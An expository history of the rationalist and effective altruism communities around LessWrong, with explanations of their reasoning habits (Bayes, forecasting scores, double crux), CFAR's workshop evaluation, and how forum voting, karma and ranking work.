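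The conferences grew quickly. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014) invited LessWrong's readers on the grounds that rationality and existential risk were "more than ever" part of the movement. HuffPost reported that more than 800 people applied for a 2015 conference at Google's campus and over 400 attended, with Elon Musk among the speakers.

The first survey of effective altruists, in 2014, suggests that work on global poverty and on the long-term future shared many supporters. Of the respondents, 71% supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (existential risk). People could choose several causes, so at least a quarter of respondents must have chosen both. The respondents were volunteers and probably keener than average.

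Money tied the organisations together more firmly. In 2011 GiveWell began working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, led by Karnofsky. In 2016 it gave CFAR about $1.3 million in two grants and MIRI $500,000, despite its "strong reservations" about MIRI's technical research. Karnofsky had advised LessWrong's readers against funding MIRI four years earlier. In 2017 Open Philanthropy began funding the Future of Humanity Institute and 80,000 Hours, which meant it was supporting organisations from all three circles.

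### The Bay Area in 2013

About two months after the first summit, CFAR co-founder Julia Galef published a diagram of the Bay Area's subcultures in *A map of Bay Area memespace* (Galef, 2013). The diagram showed the rationalists among computer scientists, start-up founders, hackers, meditators, transhumanists and several offshoots of the 1960s counterculture, with arrows for the ideas that had passed between them. Effective altruists appeared as one of the newest arrivals and "a close cousin to the rationalists".

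Galef admitted that CFAR had ended up in the Bay Area by accident. MIRI was already there and was acting as CFAR's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations on behalf of a new one. GiveWell and Leverage had just moved there from New York. Galef thought Oxford was arguably still the centre of effective altruism (EA), but with a summit and several organisations, the Bay Area now had at least a small EA scene.

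Galef credited neighbouring groups with influencing the rationalists. Start-up founders taught them to try things quickly when they might otherwise have kept theorising. Programmers passed on a disregard for age and degrees, and a habit of building alternatives to schools, hospitals and governments. People there also expected the newly rich to do something for the world, and those who funded rationalists or effective altruists connected them with everyone else they knew.

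The map is limited as evidence of who influenced whom. Galef drew an arrow only where an idea defined a group, so the map cannot show friendships, jobs or donations, and she said she had no way to depict how the mixing happened. When a reader complained that rationalists looked closer to alternative medicine than to effective altruism, Muehlhauser explained that distance on the map meant nothing. Galef also had good reason to think well of the Bay Area, because her organisation was recruiting there. One commenter suspected that the post would give anyone living elsewhere "a burning urge to move to Bay Area".

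### A name for the long-term future

By 2017 many of these people shared a priority that had no convenient name. They were usually called "people interested in x-risk reduction", which MacAskill found clumsy and outsiders thought referred only to extinction. The phrase also failed to distinguish people worried about those alive today from people concerned with the distant future, some of whom would rather reform political institutions than work on x-risk. Ord was writing *The Precipice* and needed a better term soon, so he and Joe Carlsmith started a discussion. In October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism".

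The idea behind longtermism was much older than the word itself. In 2003, Bostrom had argued that delaying the settlement of space could prevent an astronomical number of happy lives from being lived, and that reducing existential risk mattered even more than settling space quickly. Nick Beckstead, who had voted on the name "effective altruism", argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that the far future was overwhelmingly important.

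MacAskill originally defined a longtermist as someone who believed that the value of what we do today depends mostly on its effects in the very long run. By 2019 he was calling that claim "strong longtermism", and he later settled on today's milder definition, which says "*a* key moral priority" instead of "*the* key priority". He explained that most people would find the mild version attractive and resist the strong one. He pointed out that environmentalists do not claim that the environment always matters most. He was plainly thinking about publicity, but the difference also affects what believers have to do, because only the strong version puts pressure on them to pass over today's poor.

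The word "longtermism" gave the AI-focused part of effective altruism a name for its moral outlook and a counterpart to "global health" in surveys and budgets. According to the EA Forum, longtermism and existential risk received 34.3% of the movement's funding in 2022. The label was awkward for people who feared an AI catastrophe within their own lifetimes, for the same reason MacAskill had given against "x-risk reduction". Others later doubted that the word added anything. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* (2025) calls the idea "boring, disappointing, overly philosophical, and insufficiently practical". Longtermists can answer that preventing an AI catastrophe is a promising intervention, but MIRI and others were working on that long before 2017.

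### LessWrong empties out

LessWrong declined while the organisations grew. By its own account, it was busiest from 2011 to 2013, with over 15,000 page views a day at its peak, and quietest in 2016 and 2017. Many core members stopped posting around 2013. By then, more of them lived near each other in the Bay Area, MIRI had enough donors for Yudkowsky to return to research, and CFAR was developing its techniques offline. The best-known writers moved to their own blogs, where they didn't have to ask whether a subject was suitable.

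In December 2015 an administrator known as Vaniver posted *LessWrong 2.0*, a proposal to either rebuild LessWrong or close it to new posts. *LessWrong 2.0* compared the site to a booster rocket that had lifted its payload and could now fall away. Only seven users had earned more than 100 karma in the previous month. Contributors were no longer sure which topics belonged on the site, or even whether effective altruism did. One commenter, who could go weeks without talking to anyone outside rationalist social circles, saw little reason to write an essay for strangers to judge instead of talking to housemates or going to parties.

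Readers left LessWrong more slowly than writers did. Commenters on *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* pointed out that despite the talk of decline, the site still had five to ten times the traffic of the EA Forum. A newcomer following an old link could easily mistake the few people still posting for the whole community.

Many people who had left LessWrong were reading Slate Star Codex. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had been one of LessWrong's most popular contributors under the name Yvain, started the blog in February 2013. He wrote long reviews of medical and social research, along with short stories and essays on politics, a subject that LessWrong discouraged. A 2017 survey asked effective altruists how they had first heard of the movement. LessWrong came second, even after years of decline, and Slate Star Codex came fourth, just ahead of 80,000 Hours.

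Alexander took the blog down in June 2020 because a *New York Times* reporter intended to publish his full name. He alone could close what was probably the rationalists' most popular publication, and the community waited for him to reopen it. Over six thousand people, including Singer, signed a petition on his behalf within days. He restored the old posts the following month, then revealed his name himself and reopened the blog in January 2021 as Astral Codex Ten.

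Anna Salamon, another co-founder of CFAR, thought the scattering was harmful. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016), she accepted that people were still writing good things. But five rationalists in a room could no longer assume they had all read the same posts, and a writer who ignored an objection on one blog might never meet it on another. She believed the problem of AI was too hard for people to solve in separate conversations. One person replied that the site's ban on politics had driven Alexander away, and that his blog "now dwarfs LW". Readers later nominated Vaniver as the site's "benevolent dictator for life".

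In 2017 Oliver Habryka and a small team rebuilt LessWrong, which opened for public testing on 20 September. The Centre for Effective Altruism provided $80,000, MIRI supported Vaniver's part-time work, and CFAR gave the project a legal home. By then the organisations around LessWrong had salaries, offices and large donors. They had outgrown the site but wanted it back as a place for debate. CFAR and MIRI had received their grants from Open Philanthropy when it was nearly deserted.

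The new LessWrong team got part of what it wanted. *Data Analysis of LW*, which it published in May 2019, found that about three-quarters as many people were posting each month as in earlier years, and that more new users were voting than ever. The median post had doubled in length to roughly 1,000 words. But comments remained far below their old level, and the median user visited on two or three days a month, down from four or five. The team suspected that people had once used LessWrong partly as they now used Facebook. People used the revived site to publish and read, while much of the daily conversation stayed elsewhere.

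### The post-rationalists

Others left because they stopped believing in the project. The "post-rationalists" are former rationalists and effective altruists who gathered on Twitter in the 2010s around writers such as Venkatesh Rao, Sarah Perry and David Chapman. About a year after Galef published her map, a commenter on it listed "post-rationality" as an emerging subculture.

Most of them still think reasoning is useful, but they reject the assumption that whatever is hard to measure can wait. Many have taken up meditation, ritual or tarot in search of meaning and beauty. Tyler Alterman, once director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told The New Atlantis that his time there had been like a vitamin deficiency. He had screened potential friends for how useful they would be against existential risk, and regarded his own creativity as a waste of time, until depression and illness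 made him reconsider. He came to think that intuition was a powerful way to find things out, and that rationalists ignored it because it sounded mystical.

The split is less clean than this suggests. In 2013 Galef reported that meditation had become common among rationalists, and she was willing to bet that the self-improvement movements of the 1960s had found some techniques that work, whatever the merits of their theories. The post-rationalists kept the rationalists' jargon and tolerance for disreputable opinions. *Rational Magic* relies on a handful of interviews, mostly with people who had left, so it explains why some were unhappy but doesn't show how many were.

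Han, who liked the early blogs, made a different complaint in *Rat Traps* (2024). He argued that rationalist writing had become a "fandom" whose members cite one another, imitate Alexander's mannerisms and explain Bayes' theorem yet again. If he is right, the blogs had kept much of the common culture that Salamon missed, though in a form that was hard to enjoy.

### From effective altruism to AI

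Reardon, who launched a project in March 2026 to revive in-person EA groups, recalls that in 2022 the movement's rise "seemed unstoppable". EA had large groups at top universities, a friendly press and a candidate for Congress. FTX collapsed that November. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, AI safety became the most common topic on the EA Forum.

The Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's oldest centre in the network, closed soon afterwards, on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, the university's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising money or hiring since 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The university said little in public about its reasons. The freeze began well before the FTX collapse and the row over Bostrom's old email, so neither can have caused it. Some of the institute's AI policy researchers had already left in 2021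 to set up the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

80,000 Hours made AI its main focus in 2025. That October, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that some people regarded effective altruism (EA) as a "legacy movement" that would fade as AI safety grew, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can.) He proposed that effective altruists take on the parts of the transition to advanced AI that safety researchers neglect, such as the welfare of AI systems and the danger that a few people use them to seize power. This would keep EA distinct from AI safety, but it would offer little to people who had joined to fight malaria.

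Many such people feel left behind. At EA events they meet fewer colleagues who can help with their work and more people whose basic beliefs they don't share. AI safety researchers, meanwhile, have their own conferences, funders and employers, and don't need the EA label, which FTX damaged. *The soul of EA is in trouble* complains that some have gone from not mentioning EA to disparaging it. It argues that this is a mistake even tactically, because intelligent outsiders will find the connection anyway and think less of both.

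*The sad decline of effective altruism*, by a now-disillusioned participant from the mid-2010s, exempts GiveWell from its criticism, as GiveWell still works only on global poverty and is as rigorous as ever. GiveWell's co-founder Karnofsky, who in 2012 advised against giving money to the oldest AI safety organisation, now works on AI safety at Anthropic. Carlsmith, who helped start the search for the term that became "longtermism", joined Anthropic in 2025.

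## Shared texts, vocabulary and rules of argument

People across this network, whether they work at an AI company, a charity or a university, often learned to argue from the same few texts. They say they have "updated" when evidence has changed their mind, ask what somebody's "crux" is, and put percentages on guesses. Knowing the texts and sharing these habits helps newcomers find people to talk to and gain acceptance, although nobody planned this and most people don't notice it happening.

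### The reading list

The main text is Yudkowsky's Sequences, a series of essays on subjects from probability and cognitive bias to quantum physics and AI. A 2015 edition collects more than 300 of them. Much of the vocabulary comes from these essays. To "taboo" a word, for instance, is to carry on an argument without it. If two people disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, they stop using the word "sound". One then talks about vibrations in the air and the other about what a listener experiences, and they find that they didn't disagree.

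Yudkowsky reached far more people with a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. His Harry grew up with an Oxford professor and applies the experimental method to magic. In one chapter he gives Hermione a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. He tells her that 2-4-6 obeys a rule he has in mind, and she can ask whether other sets of three numbers obey it before she guesses the rule. The rule is any three numbers in ascending order. People usually suspect "even numbers going up by two", test only sets that fit this guess, such as 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, and announce the wrong answer after hearing "yes" each time.

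LessWrong's readers have surveyed themselves on and off since 2009, and the site's *Surveys* page collects the results. In the 2024 survey, the novel was the most common way people had found the site, named by 22% of those who answered the question, although it had ended almost ten years earlier. The figure was 24% in 2013 and 28% in 2023. Among the 42 respondents who had arrived within the past year, one more person had come through Scott Alexander's blog than through the novel.

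Alexander's essays are the most important later addition. His *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) gave the network a name, "Moloch", for the way competition can push people towards a result that none of them wants. Participants now use it for the race between AI companies. In 2023, a quarter of survey respondents had read all or nearly all of his collected essays, compared with 38% for the Sequences.

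Most people haven't finished the Sequences, even among those keen enough to fill in a long survey. In 2024, 41% of respondents had read nearly all of them, and about 10% had never looked at them or never heard of them. People who haven't read them all can pick up the terms from friends and newer posts, but a newcomer who raises an objection that Yudkowsky answered in 2008 may get a link instead of a reply. One LessWrong user suggested quizzing new members to check that they understood the site's norms.

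It is less clear that the reading makes anyone reason better. In an early survey, people who had found the community through the novel answered 64% of four reasoning questions correctly, against 74% for veterans of Overcoming Bias and 66% for everyone else. The 2024 organiser tested for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events more likely together than one of them is alone. Half the respondents estimated the chances of two American policy outcomes separately, one on tariffs and one on spending cuts, and averaged 36% and 23%. The other half put the chance of both at 26%, so some people were probably committing the fallacy. Those who had read nearly all of the Sequences put the joint chance at 19%, below both of their separate estimates. That is encouraging, but there were fewer than 50 of them in each half, the organiser made many such comparisons, and the Sequences discuss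 this fallacy by name.

### Probabilities, labels and bets

Outsiders first notice the communities' habit of stating beliefs as probabilities. People who use words such as "likely" can think they agree when they don't. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) handbook, retells a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who had all accepted the phrase "serious possibility" for a report. Some meant a 20% chance and others 80%.

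People can also revise a probability by arithmetic. Rationalists do this with Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how probable a claim was before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

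The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* included a question about a cancer test that comes back positive for 8% of people who don't have cancer. If 1% of the people tested have cancer, the prior odds are 1 to 99. If the test detects 90% of cases, a positive result is 90 ÷ 8, or 11.25, times as likely from someone with cancer as from someone without it. The odds then become 11.25 to 99, a probability of about 10%. Equivalently, out of 1,000 people, nine of the ten with cancer and about 79 of the 990 without it will test positive, so nine of about 88 positive results come from people with cancer.

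A second positive result multiplies the odds by 11.25 again and raises the probability to 56%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If a harmless cyst caused the first false alarm, it would probably cause the second too, so repeating the test would add almost no information. The same problem arises in a close network, where ten friends who all fear AI because they read the same essay are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

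In conversation, most people use the theorem as a reminder to ask how surprising the evidence would be if they were wrong, without doing this multiplication.

Writers who cannot give a number often put an "epistemic status" at the top of an essay, a short note on how confident they are and why. The chapter on double crux labels itself "Preliminary/tentative". It explains that the ideas behind the technique are well understood, but CFAR's extension of them to disagreements of all kinds rests on informal theories and has not yet been formally studied. Readers then know how much weight to give the chapter, and the writer can publish an unfinished idea without claiming to have proved it. But the label takes little effort to add, so writers can also use it as an excuse for not checking their claims.

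A bet is harder to fake than a verbal claim of confidence. Sabien (2023), in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, imagines two people disagreeing over whether a shop stocks some item, until one offers to bet "five to one" that they will find it on the shelf. Someone who risks $5 to win $1 must be right five times in six to break even, so the offer expresses a confidence of at least 83%. People often discover when a bet is proposed that they are less sure than they sounded. But a bet needs a question that someone can settle soon enough to be worth the trouble, and a person who bet that AI will cause human extinction could never collect.

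### Scoring forecasts

One good guess is little evidence of skill, so forecasters track their accuracy over many questions, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Did it happen? | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
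|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.13 | | 0.20 |

Both forecasters favored the correct answer on three of four questions. The bold one did better on each of those three but lost overall because of one confident mistake.

The organiser of the LessWrong surveys scored 80 people's forecasts on six questions from 2023, such as whether the Dow Jones index would rise. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.213, slightly better than answering 50% every time. The 35 who had read nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212. The best scorer had read less than a quarter of them and the worst had read nearly all. Six questions are too few to rank anybody, and a Brier score is only informative when compared with other people's scores on the same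 questions, because anyone can score well on easy ones. Still, if the Sequences greatly improved people's forecasts, these results would probably show some sign of it.

### Why disagreement looks like a fault

Rationalists also try to restate an opponent's case before they attack it. They "steelman" a view by building the strongest version of it they can, the opposite of attacking a straw man. In doing so, they risk refuting an argument nobody holds. The "Ideological Turing Test", named by the economist Bryan Caplan, avoids this by making the opponent the judge. A supporter of school uniforms passes if they can explain the case against uniforms so well that opponents of uniforms would take them for one of their own.

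These communities have an unusual attitude to disagreement, which owes a good deal to a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It applies to two people who start with the same prior probabilities and revise them perfectly by Bayes' theorem. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end, the estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence and shared none of it.

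To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ruth puts the chance of rain at 70% and Sam puts it at 40%. Consider all the situations that their common knowledge leaves possible. Ruth's private evidence divides these into groups, and her estimate must be 70% in every group, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The chance of rain across the whole set is therefore 70%. Sam's evidence divides the same set into different groups, but his estimate must be 40% in each, which makes the chance across the whole set 40%. Since they started with the same probabilities, the set cannot have two different chances of rain, so one of the estimates has to change.

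If two sensible people still disagree after a long discussion, they must therefore be breaking one of the theorem's conditions, and each can conclude that the other is being unreasonable. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that most such disagreements are dishonest, because people favour their own opinions simply for being their own. Many rationalists concluded that a lasting disagreement is a fault to find and fix.

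Real people meet none of the theorem's conditions. No one can work out all the consequences of what they know, as a perfect Bayesian would. Probability theory doesn't require two people to start with the same priors, and a priest's child and a physicist's child probably won't. People usually know each other's stated opinions but doubt, often rightly, that the other person is sincere or has reasoned well. Hanson and Yudkowsky had both written about the theorem, but they still disagreed about AI after debating it for weeks in 2008.

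Sabien draws the weaker conclusion that a disagreement is a sign that two people are reasoning differently or that one has information the other lacks. This is much easier to defend, and it is enough reason to investigate a disagreement.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) published double crux, its method for investigating disagreements, in January 2017. A crux is a belief so central to your view on the main question that you would change your mind if it turned out to be wrong. A double crux is a crux for both sides.

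Suppose one person wants school uniforms and another opposes them. The supporter believes that uniforms stop rich and poor pupils judging each other by their clothes, and would drop the idea if they didn't. The opponent thinks this is wishful, but would accept uniforms if it were true. They have found a double crux, and can look for evidence about pupils instead of repeating their opinions about uniforms. The method has five steps:

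1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining terms and choosing a test case. "You should have said hello to Steve yesterday" is easier to discuss than "you should be more outgoing".
3. List your own cruxes separately, then compare the lists.
4. Imagine that the shared crux has gone against you, and check whether you really would change your mind.
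5. Repeat with the crux itself, until you reach something you can look up or test.

Participants in a double crux succeed if they agree on what would settle the question, even if they cannot settle it yet. They are supposed to show each other the weakest support for their beliefs instead of hiding it, perhaps among ten irrelevant points, as people often do when they want to win.

CFAR admitted that finding cruxes involved "some form of magic" that it could not yet teach reliably. Many beliefs also rest on more than one reason. A person may have eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, and CFAR advises admitting this and carrying on. A more worrying failure occurs when people lack the knowledge to settle a question, because double crux can show them what they need to find out but cannot supply the answer. A commenter on the handbook chapter described several rationalists with no medical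 training who used the method to discuss something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have opened a textbook.

### What CFAR taught, and whether it worked

CFAR taught double crux and similar techniques at four-day workshops. In "goal factoring", participants list an activity's aims and look for a better way to meet each one. They also practised estimating what an hour of their time was worth, making plans of the form "when I see the stairs, I will take them", and working on a problem for a timed five minutes before calling it hard. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* also lists SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, from 2012, and the first workshops in Europe in November 2014.

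CFAR ran a small randomised trial in 2012. It decided against randomising a larger study because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then turn them away for a year. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* instead compared participants with their earlier selves. Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people filled in a questionnaire about a week before their workshop, and 135 of them did so again roughly a year later. Their average age was 27.

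Participants reported being somewhat happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work. They also said they picked up a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 before the workshop. The largest change was in planning and finishing projects, at 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant past about two-thirds of the original group. The next largest, at 0.41, was in how much they felt their emotions helped them reach their goals. Income and working hours did not change.

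The study found no clear evidence that the rationality workshop improved reasoning. In one question, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. Most people answer that they cannot tell, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34% of those asked got it right, and afterwards 43% of a different group did, a gap that chance could easily explain. Keys also tested three other biases, but the sample was too small to show that participants had them in the first place, so the study could hardly have detected an improvement.

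The study's main weakness is that it had no control group, since people in their twenties may sort out their lives without a workshop. Keys checked for this as far as the data allowed. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year at that age, compared with the 0.24 in the study, and people who answered the second questionnaire later had not improved more. The missing 61 people don't seem to explain the results either. When CFAR followed up with non-respondents from two workshops until 88% had replied, the average improvement was the same as in the whole sample. It is harder to rule out that people signed up when they felt stuck and would have recovered anyway. Keys could only check this by asking CFAR's staff, who thought that participants tended to arrive in slightly better shape than usual.

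The two largest effects are the least trustworthy. As Keys acknowledged, the workshop taught people that it is good to plan for obstacles and use their emotions, so they may have learned which answer to give. The study also could not separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of meeting other participants, and Keys counted making a new friend as one of the ways a workshop might help. One participant in an early workshop recalled thinking that the benefits depended almost entirely on who chose to come, and attending in order to meet people from the internet. Averages also hide bad outcomes, and some people later reported harm from self-improvement sessions in these circles. The study is decent evidence that most participants left satisfied and stayed satisfied, but hardly any evidence that they became more rational.

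### Writing the rules down

For years people learned these rules mostly by imitation. In early 2023 *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* set them out as a code. In it, Sabien, who had written up double crux for CFAR, asked people to avoid plainly false statements, to separate what they observed from what they inferred, to show how confident they were, and to let others take back a badly worded first attempt. For example, instead of saying "Keto works", a speaker should report what they ate, for how long, and how much weight they lost.

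Sabien based the code on about a dozen people who seemed unusually good at discussion, writing down what they did differently. Most of them had worked at CFAR, MIRI or LessWrong, so the code describes how people at the centre of the network talk. Although nobody had counted, Sabien estimated that they did these things at least ten times as often as the general public.

Rob Bensinger, who was on the list, did not quite recognise the result and wrote an alternative, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). It is more concerned with how a community treats people who disagree, while Sabien mostly corrects individual sentences. Bensinger says people may answer an argument with a counter-argument, but never with threats or by publishing someone's private details. They should reward those who change their minds, make bets or test a claim at some social risk. They should also make it easy for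 others to tell how literally to take them.

One reader objected that newcomers would mistake Sabien's post for the community's rules, like a sign that a visitor had put up in a shared garden. A critic thought that people should aim for truth and let agreement follow, whereas Sabien's code told them to aim for "convergence on truth". The same critic doubted that there could be a single rationalist way of talking, just as the laws of physics don't prescribe a single motor design. A reviewer of *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* found parts of it too obvious to be useful and other parts wrong. The reviewer thought that if a lobby keeps producing bad arguments for a harmful law, it is fine to defeat the lobby politically without refuting each argument.

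I find the last objection persuasive within limits, but the codes are meant for people who want to learn from each other, which is not what a lobby is trying to do.

### Where the rules fail

The codes demand a lot of effort. Some people protest that they would never post anything under such standards, and *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* replies that this is often "correct, thank you". These standards may keep a forum readable, but they also turn away a tired nurse or a busy civil servant who knows something the regulars don't.

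The jargon turns away more people. Sabien explains that a short phrase works well between people who already understand the idea behind it but misleads beginners because it looks simple. Bensinger asks for simple, concrete and literal language, yet also tells readers to "hug the query" (stay close to the question at issue) and to avoid relying on "fnords" (words that stir up feeling without the reader noticing). Bensinger later posted a version with less jargon, *elements of rationalist discourse*, for effective altruists. *Guidelines for productive discussions* is an alternative list for beginners, written by someone who liked Sabien's list but would not have understood it as a newcomer.

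Numerical estimates cause a different problem. In one of Sabien's model sentences, the speaker admits to "sort of making up numbers" before giving an estimate of "less than ten percent". People who repeat the estimate will probably leave out the admission, which makes a guess look like a measurement. In the 2024 survey, respondents estimated how many interconnected rail stations Tokyo has and, on average, gave themselves a 20% chance of coming within a tenth of the right answer, 882. None of the roughly 240 people did, so even a modest-sounding 20% was far too high, though the organiser conceded that the question was a poor one, and its flaws affected everyone.

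The same survey asked people to compare the value of LessWrong, money, IQ points and AI chatbots in four questions that formed a loop. Anyone with consistent values would end up at the figure they started with. Among the 73 people who answered all four, the typical respondent was off by a factor of 33. Mismatched wording explains some of this, but many of them evidently came up with numbers on the spot and were not reporting a settled view.

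These communities are too easily drawn to surprising arguments. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* recommends being more open to unusual beliefs than the average academic is. That openness let people take AI risk seriously when most experts ignored it, but it also favors clever cases for strange conclusions, which are more fun to write and share than dull cases for ordinary ones. Under Bayes' rule, which rationalists use to weigh evidence, a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 99 is still only about 9% probable after gaining an argument that is ten times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Skilled writers can often argue equally well for a false claim, in which case the argument should hardly change the odds.

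Alexander made this point against his own side in the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he found the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing. He realised that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in a field he didn't know. He concluded that most people are right to ignore a brilliant argument for a bizarre conclusion, even when they cannot find the flaw in it.

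## How voting and moderation on the forums set standards

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers and moderators enforce the communities' standards of argument. Votes affect how many people see a post, moderators decide who may post, and newcomers learn what counts as a good argument largely from how readers and moderators respond. For years the two sites ran on the same open-source program, Forum Magnum, which LessWrong's team wrote in 2017, so rules designed for rationalists often became the rules for effective altruists too. The EA Forum began moving to its own code in 2026. According to *EA Forum update*, the forum has less than one full-time engineer, and the move is expected to take 12 to 18 months.

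### Getting a post accepted

LessWrong's moderators look at every new post and review each user who posts or comments for the first time. They move rejected posts and comments to a separate public section. They tell newcomers to treat a first post somewhat like a job application. According to *Forum update* (2020), the EA Forum hid new users' posts until a moderator had reviewed the account, mainly to keep out spam.

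The Alignment Forum, which LessWrong's team runs for AI safety researchers, is stricter. Anyone can read it, but only invited members can post there directly. Its posts automatically appear on LessWrong too, where everyone else can discuss them. Each post also has a second score, which only people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum can change.

LessWrong's moderators then sort accepted posts into two classes. According to LessWrong's FAQ, "Frontpage" posts should be relevant to the site's main interests, should not depend on recent events, and should try to explain instead of persuade. Any other post is a "personal blogpost", which doesn't appear on the front page by default. An essay on why treaties fail could reach the front page, but an appeal to sign a petition by Friday would not.

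### How much a vote counts

Readers can vote a post or comment up or down, and can hold the button to cast a "strong" vote. A user's karma is the total score of everything they have written, and it determines how much their own votes are worth. These are some of the steps on LessWrong's scale, from a guide by jimrandomh and other users:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
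| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose a comment starts at zero and nine newcomers with no karma upvote it, raising its score to 9. A strong downvote from someone with 25,000 karma, worth 10 points, would then lower it to −1. If the newcomers had 10 karma each, five of them could cancel that downvote with strong upvotes.

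Each step up the scale takes more karma than the last. Ten karma points double a newcomer's strong vote, but raising a strong vote from 15 to the maximum of 16 takes another 250,000. The EA Forum adopted the same scale, though its users have less karma. In a list of the leading accounts in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, the highest had 16,729 karma, enough for a strong vote of 9.

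Karma also gives LessWrong users moderation powers. Users with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their own personal blogposts and ban people from commenting there, and those with more than 2,000 can do the same on their Frontpage posts. The site automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post or comment, which also gives them fewer chances to regain karma. Moderators can impose such limits manually, and can cancel the votes of anyone who votes from fake accounts or mass-downvotes another user's work.

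### Separating approval from agreement

An ordinary vote on LessWrong is supposed to show whether the reader wants to see more or less of something, but people also upvote what they agree with. If someone argues carefully that a popular charity is overrated, a reader who thinks the argument is good but wrong can't express both opinions in one vote.

In 2022 LessWrong therefore gave comments a second vote, for agreement. The reader in this example can now upvote the comment and also mark disagreement. Only the original vote changes the author's karma or the comment's position on the page. The EA Forum adopted the idea about two months later.

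Early reactions were mixed. Some users found two sets of voting buttons confusing, and an agreement vote on a long piece was hard to interpret when the piece made several claims. Users can also cast strong agreement votes, which are weighted by karma, so 20 points of agreement on a comment may come from only three or four veterans.

The evidence that the change helped dissenters is mostly anecdotal. The effect would be difficult to measure because nobody recorded agreement separately before 2022, so there is no earlier set of good but unpopular comments to compare with today's.

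### What reaches the front page

LessWrong's basic ranking comes from Hacker News, a technology forum. *Take the wheel, Shoggoth*, an announcement by the site's team, gives the formula:

score = karma ÷ (age + b)^a

The constant *b* stops brand-new posts from getting enormous scores, and *a* controls how quickly older ones sink. If *b* is two hours and *a* is 1.5, a two-hour-old post with 20 karma scores 20 ÷ 4^1.5, or 2.5. A 23-hour-old post with 100 karma scores 100 ÷ 25^1.5, or 0.8, so it ranks lower despite having five times the karma. It would need more than 312 karma to rank higher.

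Early votes matter most because they determine whether a post stays visible long enough to collect more. A veteran's 10-point strong vote therefore has more effect in the first hour than it would later.

Both sites adjust the karma in this formula by topic. When posts about AI threatened to crowd out other topics, LessWrong's team began treating posts on rationality and on how the world works as if they had more karma. The EA Forum reduces the karma it counts for posts about the community itself, by half for visitors without an account. *Follow and filter topics* explains that such posts collect "artificially large amounts of karma" because everybody feels able to judge them. For example, a dispute about conference admissions attracts more voters than even a very good study of deworming.

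In 2024 LessWrong's team changed the front page for logged-in users. The formula now fills half of it, and a commercial recommendation system fills the other half with posts chosen for each reader. The team wanted people to see the best work of the past decade as well as last week's. In exchange, it gave up some simplicity and the sense that everyone had read the same "newspaper" that morning.

A LessWrong experiment with recommended posts produced one of the few published measurements of how votes relate to quality on the site. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* reports that in early tests, people clicked on recommended posts 20 to 30% more often than a control group clicked on the usual list, because the system recommended the most clickbait-like titles. Votes did not help filter these out, because readers voted on such posts at least as much as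 on newer ones. The team eventually required half the recommendations to be more than a year old and accepted fewer clicks as a result.

### Curation and the yearly review

Moderators also promote work directly. LessWrong's team "curates" about three posts a week and emails them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. More than half of the subscribers typically open the email, so a few people can bring a post about 15,000 potential readers by selecting it.

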